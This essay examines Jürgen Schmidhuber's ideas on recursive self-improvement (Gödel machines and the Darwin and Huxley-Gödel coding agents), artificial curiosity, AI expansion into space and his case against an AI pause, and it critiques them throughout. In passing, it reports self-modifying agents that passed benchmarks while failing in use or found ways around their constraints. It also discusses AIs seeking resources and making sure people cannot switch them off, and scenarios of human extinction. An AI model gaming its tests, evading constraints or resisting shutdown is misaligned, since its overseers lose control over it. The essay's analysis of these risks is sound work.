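# Jürgen Schmidhuber on superintelligence, existential risk and the expansion of AI into space

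## Schmidhuber's research and why he expects superintelligence

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. He is a scientific director of IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and since 2021 he has also led the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that can remember information over long sequences, which he published with his former student Sepp Hochreiter in 1997. He is also known for his unusual view that machines will become far smarter than people and spread through space, and that humanity has little reason to fear them.

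Four terms are common in the debate over that view. A superintelligence is an AI that solves problems much better than humans in almost every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the methods it uses to improve itself. Many researchers see this as the shortest path to superintelligence, according to Schlak's article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) in the German magazine Der Spiegel. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity want.

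Schmidhuber has wanted to build a self-improving machine since he was about 15. As a boy he meant to become a physicist like his hero, Einstein, until he decided that he could do more by building an artificial scientist smarter than himself and leaving the remaining physics to it. He told this story in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. A speaker biography from April 2026, ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), still gives his main goal as building such an AI and then retiring. On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed him Chief Scientific Advisor, a post he holds alongside his others. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) adds that he will help guide its new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab.

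In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber said that the essence of intelligence would fit into about ten lines of pseudocode, enough to specify a system that keeps improving itself. This belief underlies his ambition, though most of his colleagues would reject it. If he is right, superintelligence requires one short program and enough computing power to run it, and most of his research has been a search for that program.

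He dates that search from his 1987 diploma thesis, in which he used simulated evolution to breed programs, then to breed better methods of breeding programs, then to improve those methods in turn, and so on. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) sets a demanding standard for true recursive self-improvement. The learning algorithm must be written in a general programming language with instructions that let it change its own code in any computable way, and a surrounding framework must ensure that only useful changes survive. The framework is the hard part because it has to establish whether a change is useful. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's programs tracked their reward and periodically undid any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward. In 2003 he proposed requiring a proof that a change would be useful instead.

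### The Gödel machine

The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied self-reference to software. The machine starts with a program that has two parts: an ordinary, possibly mediocre, problem solver that deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The program also contains axioms, written in a formal language, that describe the hardware, the program itself, the goal, and whatever the designer knows about the environment.

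The goal takes the form of a utility function, a formal statement of what an AI is trying to maximise. In the standard version this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E is the expected value given the axioms. Under this formula, time spent on proofs can reduce the total reward, since the machine could have used that time to earn reward. The designer can substitute any other goal that a formula can express.

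While the solver works, the searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove one particular inequality about each of them:

u(run this rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The machine rewrites its code only once it has a proof, and the rewrite may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If a better one lay ahead and were worth the wait, the inequality would be false, and consistent axioms would not prove it. The first rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for any other, and in this sense Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. The argument also covers later rewrites, because the value of a change includes the value of every later change it makes possible. The machine can even revise its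 utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

"Optimal" here means optimal relative to what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine may have to ignore some useful rewrites, however fast its hardware. The proofs also depend on the axioms, so if an axiom about the environment is false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber responds to the first problem that humans are no better off, since they cannot prove the unprovable either. That response seems too quick, because engineers often adopt improvements without proof, by trying them out.

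The practical obstacle is how long proof search takes. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. In a language with K instructions, a program of length L gets a share of K to the power −L. He shows that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the right program would need on its own, but that constant is the inverse of the program's share. With ten instructions and a program fifty instructions long, it is 10 to the power 50. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to shrink the constant, but it would have to find the first proof with the original searcher. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems a builder should supply in advance to make the machine practical, and nobody has produced a list that does so.

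It is also hard to prove that a change will improve a program built on a language model. Whether a new tool helps, for example, depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and no one has axioms that describe this dependence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, so they returned to trial and error.

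### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, and Schmidhuber is not among its authors. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. That agent analyses the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming problems. It archives any new version that works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes has strong descendants.

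After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a test built on real software repositories, up from 20.0% at the start. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which is decent evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents.

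The system could not change its language model or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Schmidhuber's group at KAUST followed in October 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the search picks parent agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In their experiments, the Darwin system's estimates had a correlation of only 0.285 with the best score an agent's descendants reached. They instead pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 7 tests out of 10 and its two offspring pass 4 each, while another passes 5 and its two offspring pass 9 each. The first family has 15 passes out of 30 and the second has 23, so the search favours the second agent despite its lower score.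 With this measure, the correlation rose to 0.778.

The paper also proves that anyone who knew the true long-run value of each family could reproduce the decisions of the 2003 Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, because the Gödel machine had only one lifetime and used resources on every step of its reasoning. The real system also has only estimates of the families' long-run values.

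On a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, the new method raised the score from 40% to 56.7% and the Darwin method raised it to 53.3%, a difference of two problems. The saving in computation is a firmer result, since the new method used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin method used 1,231. On all 500 problems of the benchmark's verified version, a longer run raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Here too, the language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stayed fixed.

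Scores have risen quickly since. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a paper from October, lists a system by Liu and colleagues that reached 78.3% on the same 60 problems and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a different language model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the search method. Other recent systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. This brings them closer to what Schmidhuber described in 2003.

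A Gödel machine with correct axioms would reject a change that lowered its true utility, but a system that relies on tests instead of proof will accept one whenever the tests miss the damage. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the lab that Schmidhuber now advises, lists failures from two years of building such systems: changes that passed the benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints.

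### Artificial curiosity

A self-improving program also needs something to do when nobody has set it a task. Schmidhuber's answer is artificial curiosity, which he has developed since 1990. It rewards an AI for experiments that improve its model of the world. In the 2017 interview, he named it among the work he is proudest of.

The agent has two parts. A world model predicts what will happen next, and a controller chooses actions. After each experiment the model learns from the result, and the controller earns a reward equal to the improvement:

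reward = old prediction error − new prediction error

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) specifies that the old and new models must be tested on the same data. Otherwise an agent could collect reward just by moving to something easier to predict. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) measures the same progress as the number of bits by which the agent can shorten its record of everything it has observed.

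Suppose the agent starts to study a mechanical toy and its prediction error falls from 0.9 to 0.2, giving it a reward of 0.7. Further study reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.19, for a reward of 0.01. The agent can now expect a larger reward from almost any unfamiliar object, so it moves on. It has to do so eventually, because the total reward from a fixed body of data equals the total fall in error, which here can never exceed 0.9.

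The rule also explains why a dark room and a screen of random noise are both dull. In the dark room, the agent soon predicts everything, so its error can't fall any further. The noise stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so its error doesn't fall there either. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the controller for prediction error itself, so noise would have kept producing reward forever. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement. He illustrates the new rule with a room of red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of noise, where the controller only has to learn to open the next red box.

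In this scheme, the controller adds the curiosity reward to whatever reward its designers give for outside tasks. Schmidhuber assumes that a better model of the world can only help with those tasks, and the 2008 paper explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. He later applied the same idea to superintelligent machines and how much attention they would give humans.

### Cheaper computing and his forecasts

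Schmidhuber expects all this within decades because computing keeps getting cheaper. He told BCG that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer. At that rate, it becomes 100,000 times cheaper in 25 years. He estimated that the human cortex had about 100,000 times as many connections as the artificial networks of the time, so LSTM networks as large as a cortex should be available at the same price by about 2041. Electronic connections are also much faster than biological ones. He therefore expected many superhuman results from larger versions of existing methods, even without another breakthrough in algorithms.

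The dates depend heavily on the starting figures. In 2015 he put the largest LSTM networks at about a billion connections and the brain at perhaps a thousand trillion. He guessed that matching the brain economically might take another decade or so of hardware development, but at his own rate that million-fold gap would take thirty years to close. In the answers that FastML collected, he also forecast that by 2035 a small portable device would have roughly the power of a human brain. These dates are all for hardware. He gave none for when AI would overtake people in general, and he admitted that he had no idea what would happen to society.

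As of late 2026, his expectation about scale looks sound, but the details look less so. Larger networks produced superhuman results well before 2041. For example, one of Sakana AI's agents finished first in a programming contest against 804 people. His trend tracks what a fixed sum buys, so companies willing to spend more did not have to wait. But the networks behind the boom in language models are transformers, a different design from the LSTMs he named. The ten-line program has not appeared either. The self-improving systems of 2025 consisted of a thin layer of editable code around a very large model that others had trained, and Schlak reports that as of July 2026 no AI could make a complete, improved copy of itself.

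In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber writes that software-based self-improvement has become practical, but that full self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. He had allowed for this in 2003, with the example of a Gödel machine that spends 10 years of a 100-year life building itself a faster computer. He told Der Spiegel that the path to such hardware is through robots that learn to operate the machines and tools that only people can handle today. Such robots could build more robots, which he calls the ultimate form of scaling.

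Work on this has barely begun. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE as crude. The software, from NVIDIA researchers, puts real robots through the kind of experimental loop that coding agents already run. If Schmidhuber is right that the last stage needs factories as well as code, its pace will depend on how fast machines can mine, manufacture and assemble, so a rule about the price of computing is not enough to predict it.

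## The argument that AIs will leave for space and lose interest in humans

Schmidhuber expects robots that build robots to leave Earth before long. At a WIRED conference in 2016, he forecast trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Afflictor's *In 2050 There Will Be Trillions Of Self-Replicating Robot Factories*. Each factory would use local rock and sunlight to copy itself. Getting from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings, so if the first one started work in 2040, the number would have to double every three months. Nobody has built such a factory even on Earth, and the date looks very optimistic.

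His longer-range forecast depends less on such details. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American's blog network, he wrote that the factories would transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. AIs would travel as radio signals, but slower spacecraft would have to carry the first receivers. The far edge of the galaxy is roughly 75,000 light-years away, so reaching it in 300,000 years would require averaging a quarter of the speed of light. No spacecraft has yet reached a thousandth of that speed limit. Still, at a hundredth of the speed of light, the trip would take under ten million years, which is short compared with the age of the galaxy.

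He imagines a huge variety of AIs rather than one machine in charge. In the essay, their utility functions partly conflict, and many of these functions are generated automatically. The AIs compete and collaborate as each tries to survive in niches that change quickly. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he put the number of different types of AI in the trillions.

If intelligence spreads so readily, it is odd that astronomers see no sign of an earlier expansion. As a boy, Schmidhuber wondered whether the great voids between galaxy clusters were regions where AIs already used all the starlight, and later whether dark matter explained the lack of signs. He gave up both ideas because gravity alone explains the voids, and our own galaxy has plenty of dark matter but is still full of visible stars. He now finds it plausible that we are the first, at least within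 the few hundred million light-years that we can observe reliably. Another possible explanation is that such an expansion is much harder than he thinks.

From this picture he concludes that humans have little to fear. His lack-of-interest argument rests on three premises about how AIs will behave, and he adds a fourth about whether the outcome is acceptable:

1. Most of the energy and matter that AIs could use is in space, so they will go there.
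2. Curious AIs will study life and human civilisation at first, then lose interest once they understand them.
3. Agents compete and cooperate mainly with those who share their goals, so AIs will deal mostly with other AIs.
4. A universe in which humans play no significant role is acceptable.

### How much sunlight Earth takes

The claim about resources is correct, and easy to check. The Sun shines in all directions, so at Earth's distance d its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

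πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. So Schmidhuber was about right when he said on the podcast that the rest of the solar system gets 2 billion times more solar energy than Earth.

The consequences for humans are less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, took up the same number in a 2024 post, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines AIs building a shell around the Sun to capture its output. Leaving a hole for Earth would reduce the energy they capture by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that AIs would not spare Earth the sunlight merely because they would lose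 so little, just as Arnault would not send someone $77.18 merely because he can afford it.

Yudkowsky raises the possibility that humans could buy the light instead. By the law of comparative advantage, a less productive party can still gain from trading with a more productive one, but trade doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Humans would have to offer something worth more to the AIs than what the AIs could make with the same light. That seems unlikely if the AIs are better than people at almost everything.

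One reader who commented on a copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* on the forum LessWrong accepted that superintelligences won't spare the light if they don't care about people. That leaves the question of whether they will care at all, and here it helps Schmidhuber's case that Earth needs only a tiny share of the Sun's light. Rich people spend small parts of their fortunes on things of no practical use to them. Jeff Bezos, for example, paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the ocean floor for museums. An AI with a very slight concern for humans could similarly keep Earth lit. But Schmidhuber's AIs are supposed to be safe because they are not interested in humans, and an AI with no interest in humans has no reason to give up even a little sunlight for them.

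The abundance may not last long either. If AIs started with as much sunlight as Earth receives and doubled their energy use every year, they would be using the Sun's entire output after about 31 years. By then Earth's share would be some of the last unclaimed energy in the solar system, and the nearest other star is more than four light-years away.

The AIs might also want the Sun itself, not just its light. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 essay, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the physical limit on computing speed rises with mass and energy. AIs that acted on this might dismantle the Sun to save its fuel. Earth would then need an artificial replacement for sunlight, and everyone on it would die if the AIs neglected to provide one.

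The more AIs there are, the less likely it is that all of them will ignore Earth. If only one AI in a million had a use for Earth, a trillion AIs would still include a million that did. Schmidhuber could answer that this variety could also help humans, since he expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life, and those might protect it. Whether the protectors prevailed would depend on how power was distributed among the AIs and whether they enforced rules on one another. He says that their competition and collaboration lie beyond our imagination, which is reasonable but gives him little basis for confidence about how they would treat Earth.

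### Before the AIs leave

All these calculations concern AIs that already have an industry in space. But the first factories have to start on Earth, where AIs and people would use the same power stations, mines and land. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would still destroy life, and cites the energy stored in the biosphere. Burning every living thing on Earth would release roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in thirty years. The Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. AIs spread around the Sun would therefore have no use for the biosphere as fuel, but AIs still confined to Earth and in a hurry might.

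Control is probably a bigger source of conflict than fuel. Until the AIs can make their own chips and spare parts in space, people can switch them off or refuse to supply them. This gives the AIs a reason both to cooperate with people and to make sure that people can't stop them. How long this period lasts depends on how small the first self-sufficient factory can be. If a few rockets could carry it, AIs might leave after taking very little from Earth. If it needed something like today's whole chip industry, they would have to build a large part of their civilisation on Earth first. Schmidhuber has not said which he expects, though the answer may matter more to people alive in this century than what happens in the asteroid belt.

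### Curiosity about humans

Schmidhuber's statements about how interested AIs will be in people seem to conflict because they describe different times. A 2017 headline in The Hindu quotes him as saying "AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us". In the same year he told BCG that superintelligent AIs would not be so interested in humans, frogs or ants. On the podcast, he explained that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, and will want to understand both completely. He said they will then lose interest, as people do with things they understand, and other AIs will become their most interesting source of information. He claims only that people will have "some sort of protection through lack of interest" in the long run.

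This argument applies artificial curiosity to people. Curiosity gives an AI a reason to keep humans around only as long as it is learning from them. That learning might never stop altogether, since people keep producing new music, laws and jokes. But an AI would weigh humans against other things it could study, and a fast-changing civilisation of machines should offer much more to learn per hour.

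A curious AI might harm the humans it studies. Its curiosity reward depends on what it learns, not on what happens to them, and an experiment often teaches more than observation. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether AIs could learn ethics, he compared them to children, whose parents let them explore but punish them for burning ants with a lens. The example is awkward for him because a child with no interest in ants would have left them alone, and it is the parents' values that protect them. Schmidhuber conceded that nobody can prove that the learners will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents.

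Humans might not welcome even a gentler kind of study. In September 2026 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that humanity could become a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026). People in that position would be alive but no longer in control of their future. An AI that wanted to understand humans also might not need all eight billion of them, just as a zoo keeps only a few animals of each species.

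Another problem with the idea that understanding ends interest is that it fits only an AI that values learning for its own sake. On the podcast, Schmidhuber also said that a general problem solver would discover curiosity as a by-product, because being curious helps it solve problems. However well such an AI understood humans, it would pay attention to them for as long as they could help or hinder its other goals, and it might act against them if they got in the way.

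### Frogs, ants and shared goals

Schmidhuber also expects AIs to be indifferent to humans because he thinks beings care mostly about their own kind. He told BCG that politicians watch other politicians and frogs are interested in other frogs. He explained to The Hindu that you should fear those who share your goals when you have to fight over them, which is why a person's worst enemy, and also best friend, is another person. People are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them.

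The phrase "share goals" covers two cases here. Two politicians may want the same office, and then their goals conflict directly. But agents with different goals can also need the same land, matter or energy. Schmidhuber accepts that AIs will need matter and energy to compute and to build more robots. Humans need them too, so the two groups could conflict even if they share no goals.

The physicist Stephen Hawking had also used ants to make this point in 2015, in reply to a teacher who complained that the media exaggerated fears of evil AI. Tegmark (2015) reproduced the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that you are probably not an ant-hater, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He thought a competent AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous even without malice. He added, crediting the researcher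 Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and more resources whatever its final goal, because both would help it achieve almost anything.

Schmidhuber partly agrees. When The Hindu asked whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, he said no, but conceded that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. He added that at least there would be no silly war like those in Arnold Schwarzenegger films. He also dismissed the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, because a brain produces about 30 watts and keeping the person alive takes far more. These are good objections to the films, but they do not address Hawking's scenario, in which humans could be exterminated by accident.

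Frogs are also a poor example. The International Union for Conservation of Nature estimates that about two-fifths of amphibian species are at risk of extinction, mostly because people have changed or destroyed their habitats.

Ants are doing better, though not quite as well as Schmidhuber suggested when he told BCG that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the humans. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, conservatively estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million per person, with a total biomass of 12 million tonnes of dry carbon, a fifth of the human figure. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, reached a similar result. They estimated the dry weight of soil arthropods at roughly 200 million tonnes, about a tenth of it ants. Carbon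 is about half of dry weight, so that makes about 10 million tonnes of carbon in ants. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, stress how uncertain such numbers have been, so the factor of five could change, but Schmidhuber is certainly right that ants vastly outnumber people.

The more telling comparison in the Schultheiss paper is with the world's wild birds and mammals, which together weigh less than the ants, and so less than a fifth as much as humanity. Ants are tiny, breed fast and live on things that people mostly don't want, while wild mammals need large areas of land, which people have taken for farms and cities. Humans also need a lot of land, as well as a stable climate and breathable air, so their prospects beside a much more capable species look closer to the mammals' than to the ants'.

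Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will go through selection, in ecologies driven by intense competition. AIs that use available matter would tend to outcompete those that leave it alone. He therefore can't rely on the common reassurance that AIs need not compete for resources because, unlike biological species, they haven't been shaped by billions of years of selection. A biologist made this argument to Hawking in the 2015 exchange, and Hawking agreed that designed AIs could in principle have any goals.

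### Whether a minor role for humans would be a catastrophe

Schmidhuber says it is fine if AIs fill the galaxy while people live on undisturbed. In the Scientific American essay he asks readers to stop thinking of humans as the crown of creation, and to see civilisation as one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. He compares the next step to the origin of life more than 3.5 billion years ago. In a keynote at a United Nations summit in Geneva, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that people can still "feel beauty in being part of this grander process". But he offers little hope of joining the AIs. People might upload copies of their minds, he writes, but those copies would have to change beyond recognition to keep up.

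This outcome might still count as an existential catastrophe, because the usual definitions include a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, even if nobody dies. In the future Schmidhuber predicts, humans keep at most one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light and nothing beyond it. How much they lose depends on what they could have had otherwise. He thinks humans could never colonise the universe themselves, which would mean they lose very little. But if people could build AIs that worked on their behalf, they might have had a say in what happened to the rest of the universe, and they would lose almost all of that.

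It also matters whose prospects count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk, defined it in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development. AIs made on Earth arguably belong to that group, so on his definition, whether their spread was a catastrophe would depend on whether what they did was worth anything. A galaxy of conscious, curious beings seems much better than one full of machines that experience nothing.

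Schmidhuber told Fridman that consciousness arises as a side effect of problem solving. On his account, an agent that learns to predict the world constantly appears in its own data, so it builds a model of itself. When it uses that model to plan, it is thinking about itself. "Now you tell me what is still missing," he said. Many philosophers would reply that experience is missing, since a system could represent itself without feeling anything. If Schmidhuber is right, the future he describes would at least contain someone who could enjoy it. His appeal to complexity does not establish even this much, because a more complex universe could be a worse one.

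Others, including Elon Musk, have moved towards Schmidhuber's view. Musk used to warn that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. By October 2026 he was saying that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

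Predicting that something will happen is different from giving a reason to want it or to help bring it about. Schmidhuber often conflates the two, as when he said in Geneva that the universe "wants to become intelligent". The universe doesn't want anything, and the people who build AI have choices. He does not seem to think the expansion is inevitable, so he could not easily defend himself by saying that the sensible thing is to accept it. He told Fridman that if humans are the first intelligent species in this part of the universe, a nuclear war could affect the development of all of it, "so let's not mess it up". If people can ruin the transition by fighting a war, they can presumably also influence which AIs they build and what those AIs care about when they leave.

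## His case against a pause and for open AI

Schmidhuber doubts that people can make those choices together. He said so most bluntly in June 2011, when he answered emailed questions from a member of the forum LessWrong. The first question in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011) was how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity. "Low for the next few months," he replied. He also thought it highly probable that, within a few decades, an AI at or below human level would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days, mainly because some of his own group's work seemed close to this.

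XiXiDu then asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly. Schmidhuber answered by quoting one of his papers, in which he had written that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody posts a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, many users will give their copies different goals, often in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will decide which goals help an AI to multiply. The survivors will define in hindsight which values were good, since only survivors promote their values.

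Readers disagree about whether this is a forecast of human extinction. It doesn't go that far, because the competition he describes is between AIs, and humans might live on beside the winners without any influence over which values prevail. But he gives no reason in the passage to think humans would be safe. In his account, AIs with hostile goals become common, and those that gather resources fastest do best. His joke about the next few months doesn't rule out extinction in the next few decades. When he later said that AIs would not exterminate people, he relied on his lack-of-interest argument, which is absent from the 2011 answers.

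The remark about survivors is plausible as a prediction of who will be left to judge, but that doesn't make their judgement correct. An army that kills everyone who objects to its values has not shown that those values are good. If "good" meant only whatever survives, any future would count as good, including one without people.

A reader called loup-vaillant noticed a tension in the answers. If an AI can leap far beyond human level within days, the first to do so might take over before it has rivals, leaving no competition among many AIs. Another commenter, David Krueger, replied that much depends on how fast the leap is, and that an AI without physical means could get stuck on practical problems. A published recipe would also let many users start at about the same time, though those with the most computers would still have a large advantage.

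### Raising AIs like children

In 2011, Schmidhuber was pessimistic about making every AI friendly, but he thinks careful developers can improve the odds that their own will be. In answers FastML collected in 2015, he guessed that there is no lasting way to control systems that pursue their own goals and are much smarter than humans. In The Hindu in 2017, he compared AIs to children because an AI can in principle learn anything that people can teach by demonstration, including values. He used Einstein as an example of how little parents can foresee, since Einstein's parents could not have predicted his discoveries or that others could use some of them for evil.

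Schmidhuber sees one advantage of AIs over children. After a self-driving car crashes, engineers can trace which artificial neurons influenced which, whereas people can only be asked what they were thinking, and they often lie. Tracing the cause helps prevent the next crash, but it can't help after a failure that nobody survives.

Interviewing Schmidhuber for the Chinese site Jazzyear, 田 (2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*) raised the worry that advanced AI leaves no room for trial and error. Schmidhuber said this was like refusing to have children because one of them might become a serial killer. But a child grows up over some twenty years among stronger adults, and a murderer can't make a million copies of himself. Schmidhuber himself estimated in 2011 that an AI might pass through the equivalent of childhood and far beyond it in a few days, which would leave its teachers little time to correct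 mistakes. The comparison does support training AI carefully, which hardly anyone disputes.

### Whether rivals would ignore a moratorium

He did support one collective appeal in 2017, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* as a founder of the Swiss company NNAISENSE. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked governments to find ways to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

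In March 2023 the same institute published a letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act. More than 31,000 people signed it. Schmidhuber, in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, predicted that many researchers, companies and governments would ignore it completely. He objected to the letter's use of "we" because ten people will give ten opinions about what is good, some of them incompatible. He argued that Great Power A will say that if it stops, Great Power B will carry on, perhaps secretly, and gain an advantage. He also said a moratorium would only hurt Switzerland's competitiveness.

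The Decoder reports that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace, as he had predicted. His objection to "we" is weaker, since people who disagree about what is good may still all prefer not to be killed. He had himself signed the weapons letter, in which the signatories asked governments to "protect us all". He could reply that the weapons letter concerned a much narrower technology and still achieved little. By 2024 he was citing cheap AI-driven drones in recent conflicts as proof that AI can be weaponised.

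The argument about great powers assumes that racing is each government's best choice whatever the others do. That is true only if the race itself is not too dangerous. Suppose a government values a lead over its rivals at 10 points and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. If its rivals have stopped, then by racing on alone it can expect to gain

10 − 1,000p

where p is the chance of catastrophe that it adds by racing. Stopping is better whenever p is above 1%. If the rivals have not stopped, the government faces much of the danger anyway and may as well race. So a government that takes the danger seriously would want to stop if it could be sure that the others had stopped too. Schmidhuber thinks the danger is small, which makes a race look unavoidable, but the size of the danger is exactly what he and the letter's signatories disagree about.

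The risk that rivals might cheat is as much a reason to work on inspections as to give up on a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible ideas of what was good, yet in 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors check.

Checking AI would be harder in one respect, because computing is getting cheaper. If Schmidhuber's price trend holds and computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $10 million in a decade. Inspectors who now need to watch a limited number of giant data centres would then have to watch many smaller ones. An agreement might therefore halt development for years rather than permanently, though even a few years would be much longer than the pause the letter requested.

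Some evidence suggests that a shared interest exists. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority. He is one researcher and does not speak for his government, but he made the case to a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 400 scientists called for a global body to contain AI. None of this shows that governments would accept inspections, and Schmidhuber may well be right that they won't.

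### The 95% claim

Schmidhuber also argued in 2023 that people should not stop AI research even if they could, because about 95% of it aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. The number looks like a guess, and even if it is correct, it doesn't measure how much harm the other 5% could do. If 95 projects each did one unit of good and one of the remaining five did 1,000 units of harm, the harm would far outweigh the good. Most research on viruses also protects people, but governments still restrict some experiments. It is also doubtful that work on general-purpose models can be divided into good and bad projects, since the same model can help a doctor and a hacker.

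The pause would have covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have stopped most of the useful work. A hospital, for example, could have kept using a small network to read X-rays.

A better version of his argument is that more people would die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to about 300,000 more deaths. But that is about one 27,000th of the people now alive, so by this measure the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 27,000. It is hard to know whether six months would have achieved even that, because it depends on what researchers would have done with the time.

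### Turning the same tools against bad actors

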